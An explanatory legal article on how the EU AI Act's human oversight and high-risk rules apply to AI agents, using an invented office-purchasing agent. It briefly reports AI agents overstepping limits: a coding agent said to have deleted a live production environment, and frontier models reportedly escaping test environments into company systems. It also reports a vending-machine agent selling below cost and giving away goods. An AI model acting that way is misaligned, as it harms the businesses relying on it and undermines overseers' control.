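# AI agents outside the high-risk categories of the EU AI Act: who must oversee them

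## AI agents and how the EU AI Act divides duties over them

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with its provisions taking effect in stages. *AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the law classifies AI systems by risk and general-purpose AI models by capability. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applications, while a general-purpose model is the large trained model that many such products run on.

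An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through software tools, with limited human involvement. Businesses use agents to write software, order stock and handle e-mail. The Act's rules on human oversight apply only to systems in its high-risk categories. Its rules on loss of control (the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model) apply only to the companies that provide the most capable models. The Act may therefore not require anyone to oversee an agent that does ordinary office work, even if the agent is built on one of those models.

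### What an agent consists of

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. The model can draft an e-mail but needs other software to send it. That software gives the model a goal, standing instructions and a list of tools, with a description of what each tool does and what information it needs. The model responds with ordinary text or a structured request to use a tool, for instance to search a mailbox for unpaid invoices. The software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. Each action the agent takes through outside software in this way is a tool call. The loop runs until the model indicates that it has finished, a preset limit stops it or a person intervenes.

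An agent's permissions determine how much harm or good it can do. It can pay an invoice only if it has credentials for the bank account and someone has allowed it to pay without asking first. Two agents can run on the same model even though one can only read a calendar and the other can delete a database. The people who build and install an agent usually choose its permissions, and the company that trained the model may know nothing about them.

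There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the Act, reserves the term for systems that independently pursue complex goals over time, use outside tools and work under "only limited or intermittent human oversight". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for the law, uses a broader definition, under which an agent must process input from its environment and act on it in ways that may affect that environment. A chatbot that looks up the weather with a single tool call might meet this definition. The difference matters little at present because neither definition has legal force, but it would matter a good deal to anyone drafting a rule specifically for agents.

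### An office agent

Suppose a small software firm builds an office agent. The firm has no model of its own, so it pays for access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available. It writes the surrounding software, which sends requests to the model through an API (a connection between programs), and sells the product to businesses under its own name. One buyer, a wholesaler, connects the agent to its mailbox, supplier accounts, bank and customer database. The agent then reads incoming email, orders stock when supplies run low, pays invoices and edits customer records.

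The wholesaler buys the agent so that nobody has to approve each step, but this is also the main source of risk. The agent can pay a forged invoice from the inbox, or misread a quantity and order a lorry-load of goods, before anyone checks.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried something fairly close to this. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, in 2025 it put Claude in charge of a small office vending machine, with instructions to choose stock, set prices, manage inventory and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for specialty drinks and adjusted its stock to what employees liked. But it also repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and ended the month at a loss. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when told it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's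 security staff. A second trial, with newer models and another agent acting as "CEO", went much better in Anthropic's own offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, agents in the same arrangement lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

The sums were trivial, and models from 2025 are a poor guide to how often a current one would make mistakes. The more durable finding, which Gardhouse and colleagues stress, is that Claude's mistakes occurred throughout its period of operation rather than in a single output. If that is typical of agents, an inspection before sale would miss many of the problems, and so would a check on any one order or payment. Someone would have to follow the agent's work as it happened.

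### Model, system and use

None of the Act's legal layers is called "agent". The European Commission's online edition of the Act gives the official wording of its terms on the definitions page, *Article 3*. Three of those terms matter most here.

Article 3(63) defines a **general-purpose AI model** as an AI model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks regardless of how its provider markets it, and can be integrated into many downstream systems. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. The frontier model behind the office agent is clearly a general-purpose model.

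Under Article 3(1), an **AI system** is a machine-based system built to work with some degree of autonomy, which may go on adapting once it is in use. It has a goal, stated or implied, and infers from its input what to produce. The result might be a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or a piece of content, and it must be able to "influence physical or virtual environments". The office agent easily meets this definition because it works fairly autonomously, infers from an e-mail that the wholesaler needs more stock, and produces an order that has effects outside the system.

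The remaining layer is use, which the Act captures through the **intended purpose**. Article 3(12) defines this as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions, as set out in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation. The test for high-risk status starts from the intended purpose, so the software firm's own documents strongly influence which rules apply to its agent. This works better for a product with one job than for an agent that can take up almost any task a user types in. Such an agent may also be a general-purpose AI system, which Article 3(66) defines as a system built on a general-purpose model and capable of serving a variety of purposes.

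### Who is a provider and who a deployer

The Act uses the word **provider** for the makers of both models and systems. Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, or puts the system into service, under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. The *model provider* is the company that develops the frontier model and places it on the EU market. The *system provider* is the software firm, which builds the finished agent and offers it under its own name. Article 3(68) also calls such a firm a "downstream provider" because it integrates an AI model into its system, whether the model is its own or another company's.

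The wholesaler is the **deployer**, which Article 3(4) defines as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity. A freelancer is therefore a deployer when using an agent to handle business correspondence, but not when using it to plan a family holiday.

One company can hold more than one of these roles. If the wholesaler's IT staff had built the agent, the wholesaler would be both system provider and deployer, because "putting into service" in Article 3(11) includes supplying a system for one's own use. A frontier company that sells an agent built on its own model is both model provider and system provider.

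Such mergers partly determine who supervises the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI supervision, exclusive competence over a system when the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, develop both the model and the system. Exceptions apply to certain sectors. The office agent's builder has no corporate tie to the model's developer, so the Commission supervises the model while national authorities supervise the agent and the wholesaler's use of it.

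The split causes practical problems even when everyone acts in good faith. The model provider knows from testing how the model tends to fail, but not which suppliers the wholesaler trusts. The software firm knows what each tool can do. The wholesaler can spot a suspicious invoice, but probably could not tell why the agent paid it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents amplify existing information gaps between these roles, and that duties based on provider disclosure do not adequately address such fragmented responsibility.

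### The Commission's answer on agents

The European Commission says the Act applies to AI agents, even though lawmakers drafted it before agents came into wide use. Agents "are not a separate category of AI", and the Commission considers the definitions of AI system and general-purpose model sufficient to cover them. An agent will typically contain at least a general-purpose model. It will usually be an AI system as well, because most agents have some form of interface, which counts as a component of a system. The rules for both then apply.

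This seems right about coverage, and Gardhouse and colleagues likewise conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act. But a rule's conditions apply to agents as they do to other AI systems, and most of the Act's substantive obligations for systems depend on high-risk status. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt whether the framework suits agents even where it applies. They argue that it assumes one can draw a boundary around a system at deployment, that the system's risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the actors have distinct roles. The office agent fits at least the first two assumptions poorly, because the wholesaler can connect a new tool to it at any time.

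The European Commission calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary" and adds that the AI Office will, if necessary, consider developing strategies for the risks agents pose. The European Parliament and Council have since added to the Act's annexes a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. One code, for emerging technologies, includes "Agentic AI". It helps describe which systems an assessment body is competent to examine, but places no duty on anyone who builds or runs an agent.

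### Risk tiers and the timetable

For systems, the European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. At the top are nine banned practices, among them harmful manipulation and social scoring. High-risk systems come next, with the heaviest duties short of a ban: these are safety components of regulated products, or such products themselves (Annex I), and systems for listed uses in sensitive fields such as employment and education (Annex III). Below them, certain chatbots and content generators carry duties of transparency. Everything else poses minimal risk, and the European Commission states that the majority of AI systems need meet no additional legal obligations beyond existing law. (That is slightly too generous, because the Act's provision on supporting staff AI literacy extends to providers and deployers of all AI systems.)

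The Act classifies general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. Every provider of such a model has documentation and copyright duties, some of which are relaxed for open-source models. Providers of the most advanced models, which are classed as models with systemic risk, must also assess and mitigate that risk. The European Commission presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. An office agent can therefore be in or near the lowest risk category for systems even if it runs on a model with systemic risk.

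The duties start on different dates, which the European Parliament's research service sets out in a timeline updated in October 2026:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, at first without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; enforcement, including against model providers |
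| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate material without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the regulated products covered by Annex I |

Regulation 2026/1744, commonly known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the last two dates. According to the text in the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June, though secondary accounts disagree about when the legislature adopted the regulation. It is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply.

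The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. According to the European Parliament's research service, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

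The postponement covers the part of the Act that contains the human oversight duties, so as of December 2026 the Act does not require human oversight even for high-risk agents. The European Commission gives filtering job applications as an example of a high-risk use, but until 2 December 2027 the Act will not require a person to oversee an employer's agent that rejects applicants overnight. The wait may be longer for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, because the rules will cover them only after significant changes in design. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agent providers often switch to newer models and add tools, so many agents may lose this exemption quickly, though the provision itself contains no test for when such a change is significant.

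The law sets a date for high-risk agents, but none for the office agent as long as its intended purpose stays outside the high-risk categories. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Commission spokesperson said in September 2026 that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The spokesperson was answering a call to slow AI development, made after several frontier models had got out of test environments and into real companies' systems. The duties the Commission cited in support, on systemic risk and loss of control, bind the providers of advanced models, not the firm that built the office agent or the wholesaler that gave it access to a bank account. The questions are whether anyone in this chain must monitor such an agent while it works, with the power to stop or correct it, and what rules written specifically for agents would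 add.

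## When an AI agent counts as high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, an agent can be high-risk either as part of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III. If neither applies, its provider and deployer have none of the high-risk duties, including human oversight, no matter how capable the underlying model is or how long the agent works alone.

Article 6 leaves a good deal open, so the Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the delay was a major reason the Digital Omnibus moved so quickly, and that more than 110 EU businesses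 were among those lobbying for a two-year pause in enforcement.

The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers them a strong indication of how the Commission will approach classification, and expects national market surveillance authorities (the bodies that police products on sale) to follow them. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission moved its consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the Commission's readings below come from the May draft and could still change.

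### The product route

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the provider must intend it as a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or the system must itself be such a product. Second, those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The Omnibus narrowed this route because the European Parliament and Council thought the original definition of "safety component" could make more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. A component now qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would create such dangers. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not qualify, unless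 its failure would endanger health and safety. Offices buy agents mostly for functions like these. An agent that sets the dose on an infusion pump would probably qualify, while one that logs the pump's running hours for the accounts department would not.

A product's need for outside assessment also does not count if it arises solely from other risks, such as radio interference, so an agent inside a smart speaker does not become high-risk just because someone has to test the speaker's transmitter. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the Commission treats the Act's definition of "safety component" as independent of those in other laws, so providers cannot borrow a broader or narrower one from the law on their own kind of product.

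The office agent from the previous section is not part of any such product, so it can be high-risk only because of what it does.

### The uses listed in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
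- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Working in one of these areas makes an agent high-risk only if it is put to a use listed for that area. The European Commission treats each list as exhaustive. For essential services, the listed uses are deciding eligibility for public benefits, judging individuals' creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and handling emergency calls. An agent that reconciles a bank's accounts does none of these.

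A provider can also take a listed system out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidation of the amended Act, gives the four conditions, any one of which is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned forms into text.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished document.
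- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A check for anomalies in a teacher's grading is the standard example.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions an official will need when assessing a claim.

The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly because they remove protections for fundamental rights. The exception for procedural tasks covers a system that sorts documents into fixed folders, but not one that labels them "useful" or "less useful", because those labels are value judgements. The exception for preparatory tasks does not cover a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case. However, once a system meets one of the conditions, there is no further test of how dangerous it is, and the provider may treat it as exempt even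 if some risk remains.

These exceptions fit simple tools better than agents. An agent that pursues a goal over several steps usually has to evaluate something along the way, and in a listed use that is often a person.

None of the four exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of an individual, such as work performance, reliability or behaviour. Predicting how people will behave is profiling, but simply grouping them by age or height need not be. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions could fit the exception for detecting patterns, but it does not qualify because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

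Profiling only removes an exception for systems already within Annex III, so it does not make a system high-risk by itself. An agent that profiles shoppers to choose which shoe advertisements to show them is not high-risk, because selling shoes is not a use listed in Annex III.

### The office agent at the edges

Writing software, ordering stock, paying invoices and answering e-mail are not listed uses, so the office agent is not high-risk as sold. But a wholesaler also gets e-mails about jobs, and some of its suppliers and drivers may be self-employed individuals. The draft gives many examples of such cases, with quite fine distinctions between them, and the table adapts some of them to an ordinary business.

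| Task | Status in the May 2026 draft | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging job applications by e-mail | Exempt | Does not affect who gets the job |
| Fitting interviews into people's diaries | Exempt | Purely logistical |
| Filing CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | Organises information without judging it |
| Scoring applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview | High-risk | Evaluates candidates |
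| Giving delivery slots to drivers according to their response times | High-risk | Allocates work by individual behaviour |
| Giving out jobs by availability and location alone | Outside Annex III | Uses neutral, external criteria |
| Comparing suppliers' tenders | Outside Annex III | Judges the offer, so long as it does not in effect select the person |
| Checking a company's credit from its accounts | Outside Annex III | Does not evaluate an individual's finances |

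An agent with access to the company mailbox could do several of these tasks in a morning. If the software firm's sales material mentions recruitment mail, the firm would probably have to rely on an exception even for sending acknowledgements and managing diaries. It would then have to document its assessment before sale and register the agent in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council simplified the registration in the Omnibus but kept the duty. A provider whose agent has no listed use has neither duty.

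### Purpose, not autonomy

None of these steps measures how independently the agent acts. For Annex III, the European Commission says "the only relevant determinant" is whether the intended purpose includes a listed use. Human involvement does not change the area in which a system works, so it does not change the classification. One of the draft's high-risk examples is a tool that scores CVs and proposes the best five candidates, even though recruiters can overrule it. A human role can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot exempt a system just by requiring someone to sign off on its output.

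The converse follows, although the Commission does not spell it out. If adding a person does not take a system out of the class, removing one does not put it in. An agent that runs the wholesaler's purchasing for a month without human contact stays outside, while the CV tool is high-risk even though it takes no action of its own. (Autonomy is a factor when the Commission considers adding uses to Annex III, but not when a provider classifies a particular agent.)

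The provider has to assess the intended use before it places the system on the market. If a customer later connects the office agent to five more tools, its classification stays the same as long as its purpose doesn't change.

### General assistants and paragraph 12

Intended purpose is fairly easy to establish for a product that does one thing, but much harder for a general assistant that will attempt almost anything a user asks for. The Commission addresses this problem in paragraph 12 of the general part of the draft guidelines, which is probably their most important paragraph for agents.

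A system that its provider presents as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions will be high-risk unless the provider's documents consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses. Without such limits or exclusions, the European Commission will deem the system's intended purpose to include those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The documents include contracts, terms of service, usage policies, instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

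According to the Commission, a clause in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses does not help a provider whose presentation, examples or product positioning promotes those uses. The provider must describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently across all its materials.

Under paragraph 12, a general assistant is high-risk if its website shows a manager using it to shortlist job applicants, even if its terms of service forbid use in recruitment. If the provider removes that example and repeats the prohibition throughout its instructions and sales material, the same software is probably not high-risk. The provider only has to keep its wording consistent, and paragraph 12 does not require it to make the assistant refuse when a user uploads CVs.

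A maker of general assistants could object that it would have to meet the high-risk requirements for a product that most customers might use only to summarise meetings, merely because it had not ruled out other uses. It could also argue that the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately. The Commission acknowledges in paragraph 10 that such misuse is, by definition, outside the intended purpose. A provider that never mentions hiring has arguably not specified it, and if an unmentioned use can count as intended because it was foreseeable, the two definitions start to merge. Article 25 gives the objection some support. It covers people who change the purpose of a general-purpose AI system "which has not been classified as high-risk", so the legislature evidently expected some of these systems to start outside the class.

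The Commission's position has some support in the Act, whose definition of intended purpose includes promotional material and statements. A provider that advertises an assistant for every kind of office work has included hiring, and it would be odd if it avoided the legal consequences of advertising the assistant for hiring alone. Without paragraph 12, the duties would tend to fall on the customer who typed the request, who generally knows less about the system than its provider does. The provider can also avoid the classification by properly excluding the listed uses, though this takes some careful drafting and may lose it some sales to personnel departments. Article 25 would still apply to assistants with proper exclusions.

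The Commission's position seems strong where a provider's marketing contradicts its disclaimer. The Court of Justice would be more likely to reject the Commission's treatment of silence, if it ever rejected part of paragraph 12.

### Agents that work through other agents

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents. For example, an orchestrator, an agent that gives tasks to other agents and combines their results, could use four sub-agents to screen job applicants. One copies job histories from CVs into a table, another adds up years of experience, a third compares the totals with the job advertisement, and a fourth sorts the list and drafts invitations to the top ten. Each task looks clerical, and the first sub-agent might well qualify for an exception on its own.

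Under the draft, this arrangement would not avoid high-risk classification. When several AI systems form part of a more complex one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, the European Commission treats them as a single system. An exception that would cover one component then does not apply. The Commission expressly includes agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, so the four recruitment agents and their orchestrator are one high-risk system. A component can fall outside that system only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision, as might be true of an agent that books meeting rooms after the choice has been made.

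Linked actions count as high-risk only if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. An orchestrator that runs a warehouse's purchasing through fifty sub-agents is not high-risk, even if nobody can follow everything it does.

The rule will be harder to apply when the sub-agents come from different companies. The provider of the combined system is presumably the firm that offers the orchestrator under its own name. If the system is high-risk, Article 25(4) requires the firm and its suppliers of AI systems, models and tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. Free and open-source tools and components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. Such agreements are manageable with three suppliers, but it is difficult to see how they would work for an orchestrator that finds new tools while it is running.

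### When the customer changes the purpose

Suppose the wholesaler receives sixty applications for a warehouse job, and a manager tells the office agent to rank them. Ranking applicants is a listed high-risk use, and probably no exception applies because it involves evaluating individuals. But the software firm sold the agent to handle stock and invoices, and we assume its documents consistently exclude recruitment.

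Under Article 25(1)(c), the wholesaler is responsible. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, a deployer that modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and takes on the provider's obligations. The same applies to a company that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one. Once the postponed rules apply, a wholesaler with one personnel manager could therefore have these obligations.

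It is less clear what it takes to "modify the intended purpose". The Act defines that purpose by what the provider has written, and the wholesaler has not rewritten anything. A saved recruitment workflow connected to the careers mailbox looks like a modification, but a single request might not be. If a single request does not count, the agent stays outside the high-risk class and nobody has high-risk duties for that ranking, although it affects the applicants in the same way. The European Commission restates the rule in paragraph 14 of the draft and is preparing separate guidelines that will explain in more detail when Article 25 applies.

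Once the wholesaler becomes the provider, the software firm ceases to be the provider of that specific system but must help its successor. The 2024 text already contained a general duty to cooperate and an opt-out from it. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council spelled out what cooperation includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
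- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The information about failure modes may be the most useful of these to the wholesaler.

None of this applies if the initial provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. (Read literally, this exception covers the whole paragraph, so it also disapplies the rule that the initial provider stops being the provider. The legislature probably did not intend that, because the exception's closing words mention only cooperation and documentation.) The software firm has a strong reason to include such a statement, because similar wording helps keep its agent outside the high-risk class under paragraph 12.

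A fair argument for the opt-out is that a firm should not have to support a use it has forbidden. But the customers most likely to adopt a listed use by accident are probably small businesses that never read the terms closely. They would take on a provider's duties without any right to the documents needed to fulfil them. Such a customer might try to rely on the written agreement under Article 25(4) instead, because the opt-out does not extend to that paragraph. But it would have to seek that agreement from a firm that had forbidden the use.

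### Misclassified agents

Providers classify their own agents, and Article 80 is the main check on those classifications. According to the European Commission's summary of the article, a market surveillance authority may evaluate a system's classification, call on the provider to make the system meet the high-risk requirements, and ask for corrective action. The authority can also impose penalties if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid those requirements.

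The AI Office generally holds these powers over agents that model providers build on their own models. Under the Omnibus, the Office may order a company to explain a system and provide access to it. A national authority with good reason to suspect an infringement can refer the case to the Office, which must state within four months whether it intends to act. A national authority's complaint would probably follow this route if a frontier company had built the general assistant advertised for hiring.

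The Commission presents Article 80 as a safeguard against misuse of the Article 6(3) exceptions. It should work best there, because a provider that uses an exception has registered its system and must hand over its written assessment on request. But if a provider decides that its agent has no listed use, there is no registration to check, and an authority would have to learn of the problem from an advertisement, a complaint or an accident. It would have even less information if a customer had quietly started using an office agent to process job applications.

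### How many agents fall outside

Nobody appears to have counted the agents that are not high-risk, and the EU database will not show how many there are, because providers do not have to register systems that fall outside Annex III. The number is clearly large, however. The European Commission writes that limiting the Annex III list avoids unnecessary burdens for most AI systems, even within the eight areas it covers. The list also includes almost none of the coding, purchasing, bookkeeping and correspondence that businesses buy agents to do.

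Only some agents fall outside the high-risk categories because of how their providers describe them. A coding agent is outside because the legislature did not list programming, and its provider's documents make no difference unless they promote some other use. For general assistants, the provider's wording can decide the classification. These assistants can also move most easily from handling stock orders to handling job applicants, so providers have the most control over classification where the boundary is easiest to cross. If the Commission adopts paragraph 12 as drafted, many providers will probably find it cheaper to write consistent exclusions than to meet the high-risk requirements. Paragraph 12 would then bring fewer assistants into the high-risk class than its wording suggests, and customers would take on more of the responsibility for listed uses.

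## The human oversight duties that apply only to high-risk agents

If the office agent were high-risk, Article 14 of the Act would require the software firm, as provider, to supply the means to supervise it, and Article 26 would require the wholesaler, as deployer, to appoint a supervisor, once the postponed rules apply. Further duties on logging and risk management would support these two. Because the agent is not high-risk, neither company has these duties.

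### What the provider must build

Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A high-risk agent's autonomy therefore affects how much oversight it needs, although autonomy plays no part in deciding whether an agent is high-risk.

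Under Article 14(4), the provider must enable the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
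- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

If the software firm also sold an agent that ranks job applicants, it would have to give the personnel manager enough information to interpret the ranking, a way to change it, and a way to stop the agent before it sent out rejections.

However, the manager would not have to sit and watch. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and oversight, notes that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, reads the general rule slightly more strictly. Its non-binding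 *Human oversight guideline* (2025) says a human must be present at some point in the process, but accepts that intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

The requirement on automation bias is probably the weakest of the five, because the provider only has to make awareness possible. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. AESIA suggests a more practical measure, a "forced error" mode that tests whether the people using a system trust it too much. For an agent that prepares payments, this might mean occasionally putting a fake invoice in the approval queue.

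### What the deployer must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer of a high-risk system must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use it following the provider's instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system based on those instructions. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

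If a deployer has reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

The competence rule would prevent an employer from assigning oversight to a trainee who cannot overrule the agent, but it does not require the overseer to be independent of the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents ask their users for approval during operation, which blurs the line between user and overseer. At the wholesaler, the person clicking "approve" would probably be the clerk who gave the agent the task and wants it finished.

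### Logs and risk management

The supporting duties fall mainly on the provider. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including the events a deployer needs for monitoring. Under Article 19, the provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system before sale, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. This process continues for as long as the system is in use. If the provider has reason to think a system it has sold breaks the rules, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

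Logs are particularly important for agents, because without them it may be impossible to work out why an agent paid a supplier twice for one delivery. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. An office agent that is not high-risk can drift in the same way without breaching those requirements. Its builder will probably keep some logs anyway, if only to fix faults, but these articles do not require them.

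### Whether deployers must carry out the oversight

The better these duties work, the more the wholesaler and its trading partners lose by the agent's exclusion. Gardhouse and colleagues think the duties work badly for agents, partly because the Act places so little of the burden on deployers. On their reading, providers must design for oversight and tell deployers what measures to take, but deployers do not have to implement those measures. They say the general duty to follow instructions "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms". They regard the monitoring duty as passive observation, with content that depends on what the provider has written. The only explicit oversight duty left to deployers is to assign competent people, although deployers are closest to what the agent does.

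The text of the Act seems to require more than this. Article 13(3)(d) requires the provider to include the Article 14 oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take measures to follow those instructions. If the instructions for a recruitment agent require a manager to confirm every rejection, an employer that lets the agent reject people without confirmation is not following them. Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", wording that would be odd if implementation were optional.

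AESIA also says that the deployer must implement the measures, and VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), guidance from a German technology organisation, lists implementation among the deployer's tasks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of oversight planned in advance, argues only that Article 26(1) could oblige a deployer to set out such a plan. None of these readings is authoritative, and the European Commission has not yet issued its guidelines on provider and deployer obligations.

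On balance, the reading that binds deployers is better. But much of the criticism still holds, because the deployer's duty is only as demanding as the provider's instructions. If the instructions say "review the agent's activity regularly", a deployer who briefly checks a dashboard once a week has probably complied. Such minimal instructions might put the provider in breach of Article 14, but an authority would then have to pursue the provider rather than the deployer.

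### Whether people can follow and reverse what an agent does

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that Article 14(4) presupposes control that is difficult to establish over agents. People would have to be able to follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and it would have to be technically possible to halt or reverse its actions. Agents can work much faster than anyone can read, especially when several of them interact. An emergency shutdown triggered by particular events works only if someone has anticipated them. Rolling an agent back requires a known safe state, which may not exist. If someone stops the office agent after it has paid for stock but before it has arranged delivery, the wholesaler still has to sort out a half-finished transaction, and stopping the agent will not recover the payment if it went to a fraudster.

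Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, give the example of Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which they say deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and triggered a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. A stop button would have helped only if someone had pressed it before the deletion. (Programming is not a listed high-risk use, so Article 14 would not ordinarily require a coding agent to have one.)

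An agent's provider may also know too little about the underlying model to help customers oversee the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's disclosure duties for model providers not detailed enough to support hands-on oversight.

These difficulties are real, but Article 14 is more flexible than the criticism suggests. It lists disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as alternatives, and it requires each ability only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could therefore let staff block irreversible payments before they leave the account. Gardhouse and Oueslati also object that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention. They argue that meaningful control of agents requires technical infrastructure such as automated logging and anomaly detection. Article 12 already requires the logging. Their point about anomaly detection is stronger, because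 Article 14 requires that people can detect anomalies but does not expressly require software that flags them.

Technical standards may settle some of this. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has clauses on reaction time, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. The drafters therefore do not seem to think that Article 14 always requires continuous monitoring. DIN gave 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry, so the text may still change.

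### Reviewing 3,000 actions a day

The simplest way to oversee the office agent would be to have a person approve everything it does. In an invented example, the agent makes 3,000 tool calls a day and each approval takes 20 seconds. Of those calls, 400 change something outside the agent. Forty of the 400 are payments, and six of the payments are above €1,000. The example allows two minutes for checking a large payment.

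| What a person approves | Actions per day | Time for each | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
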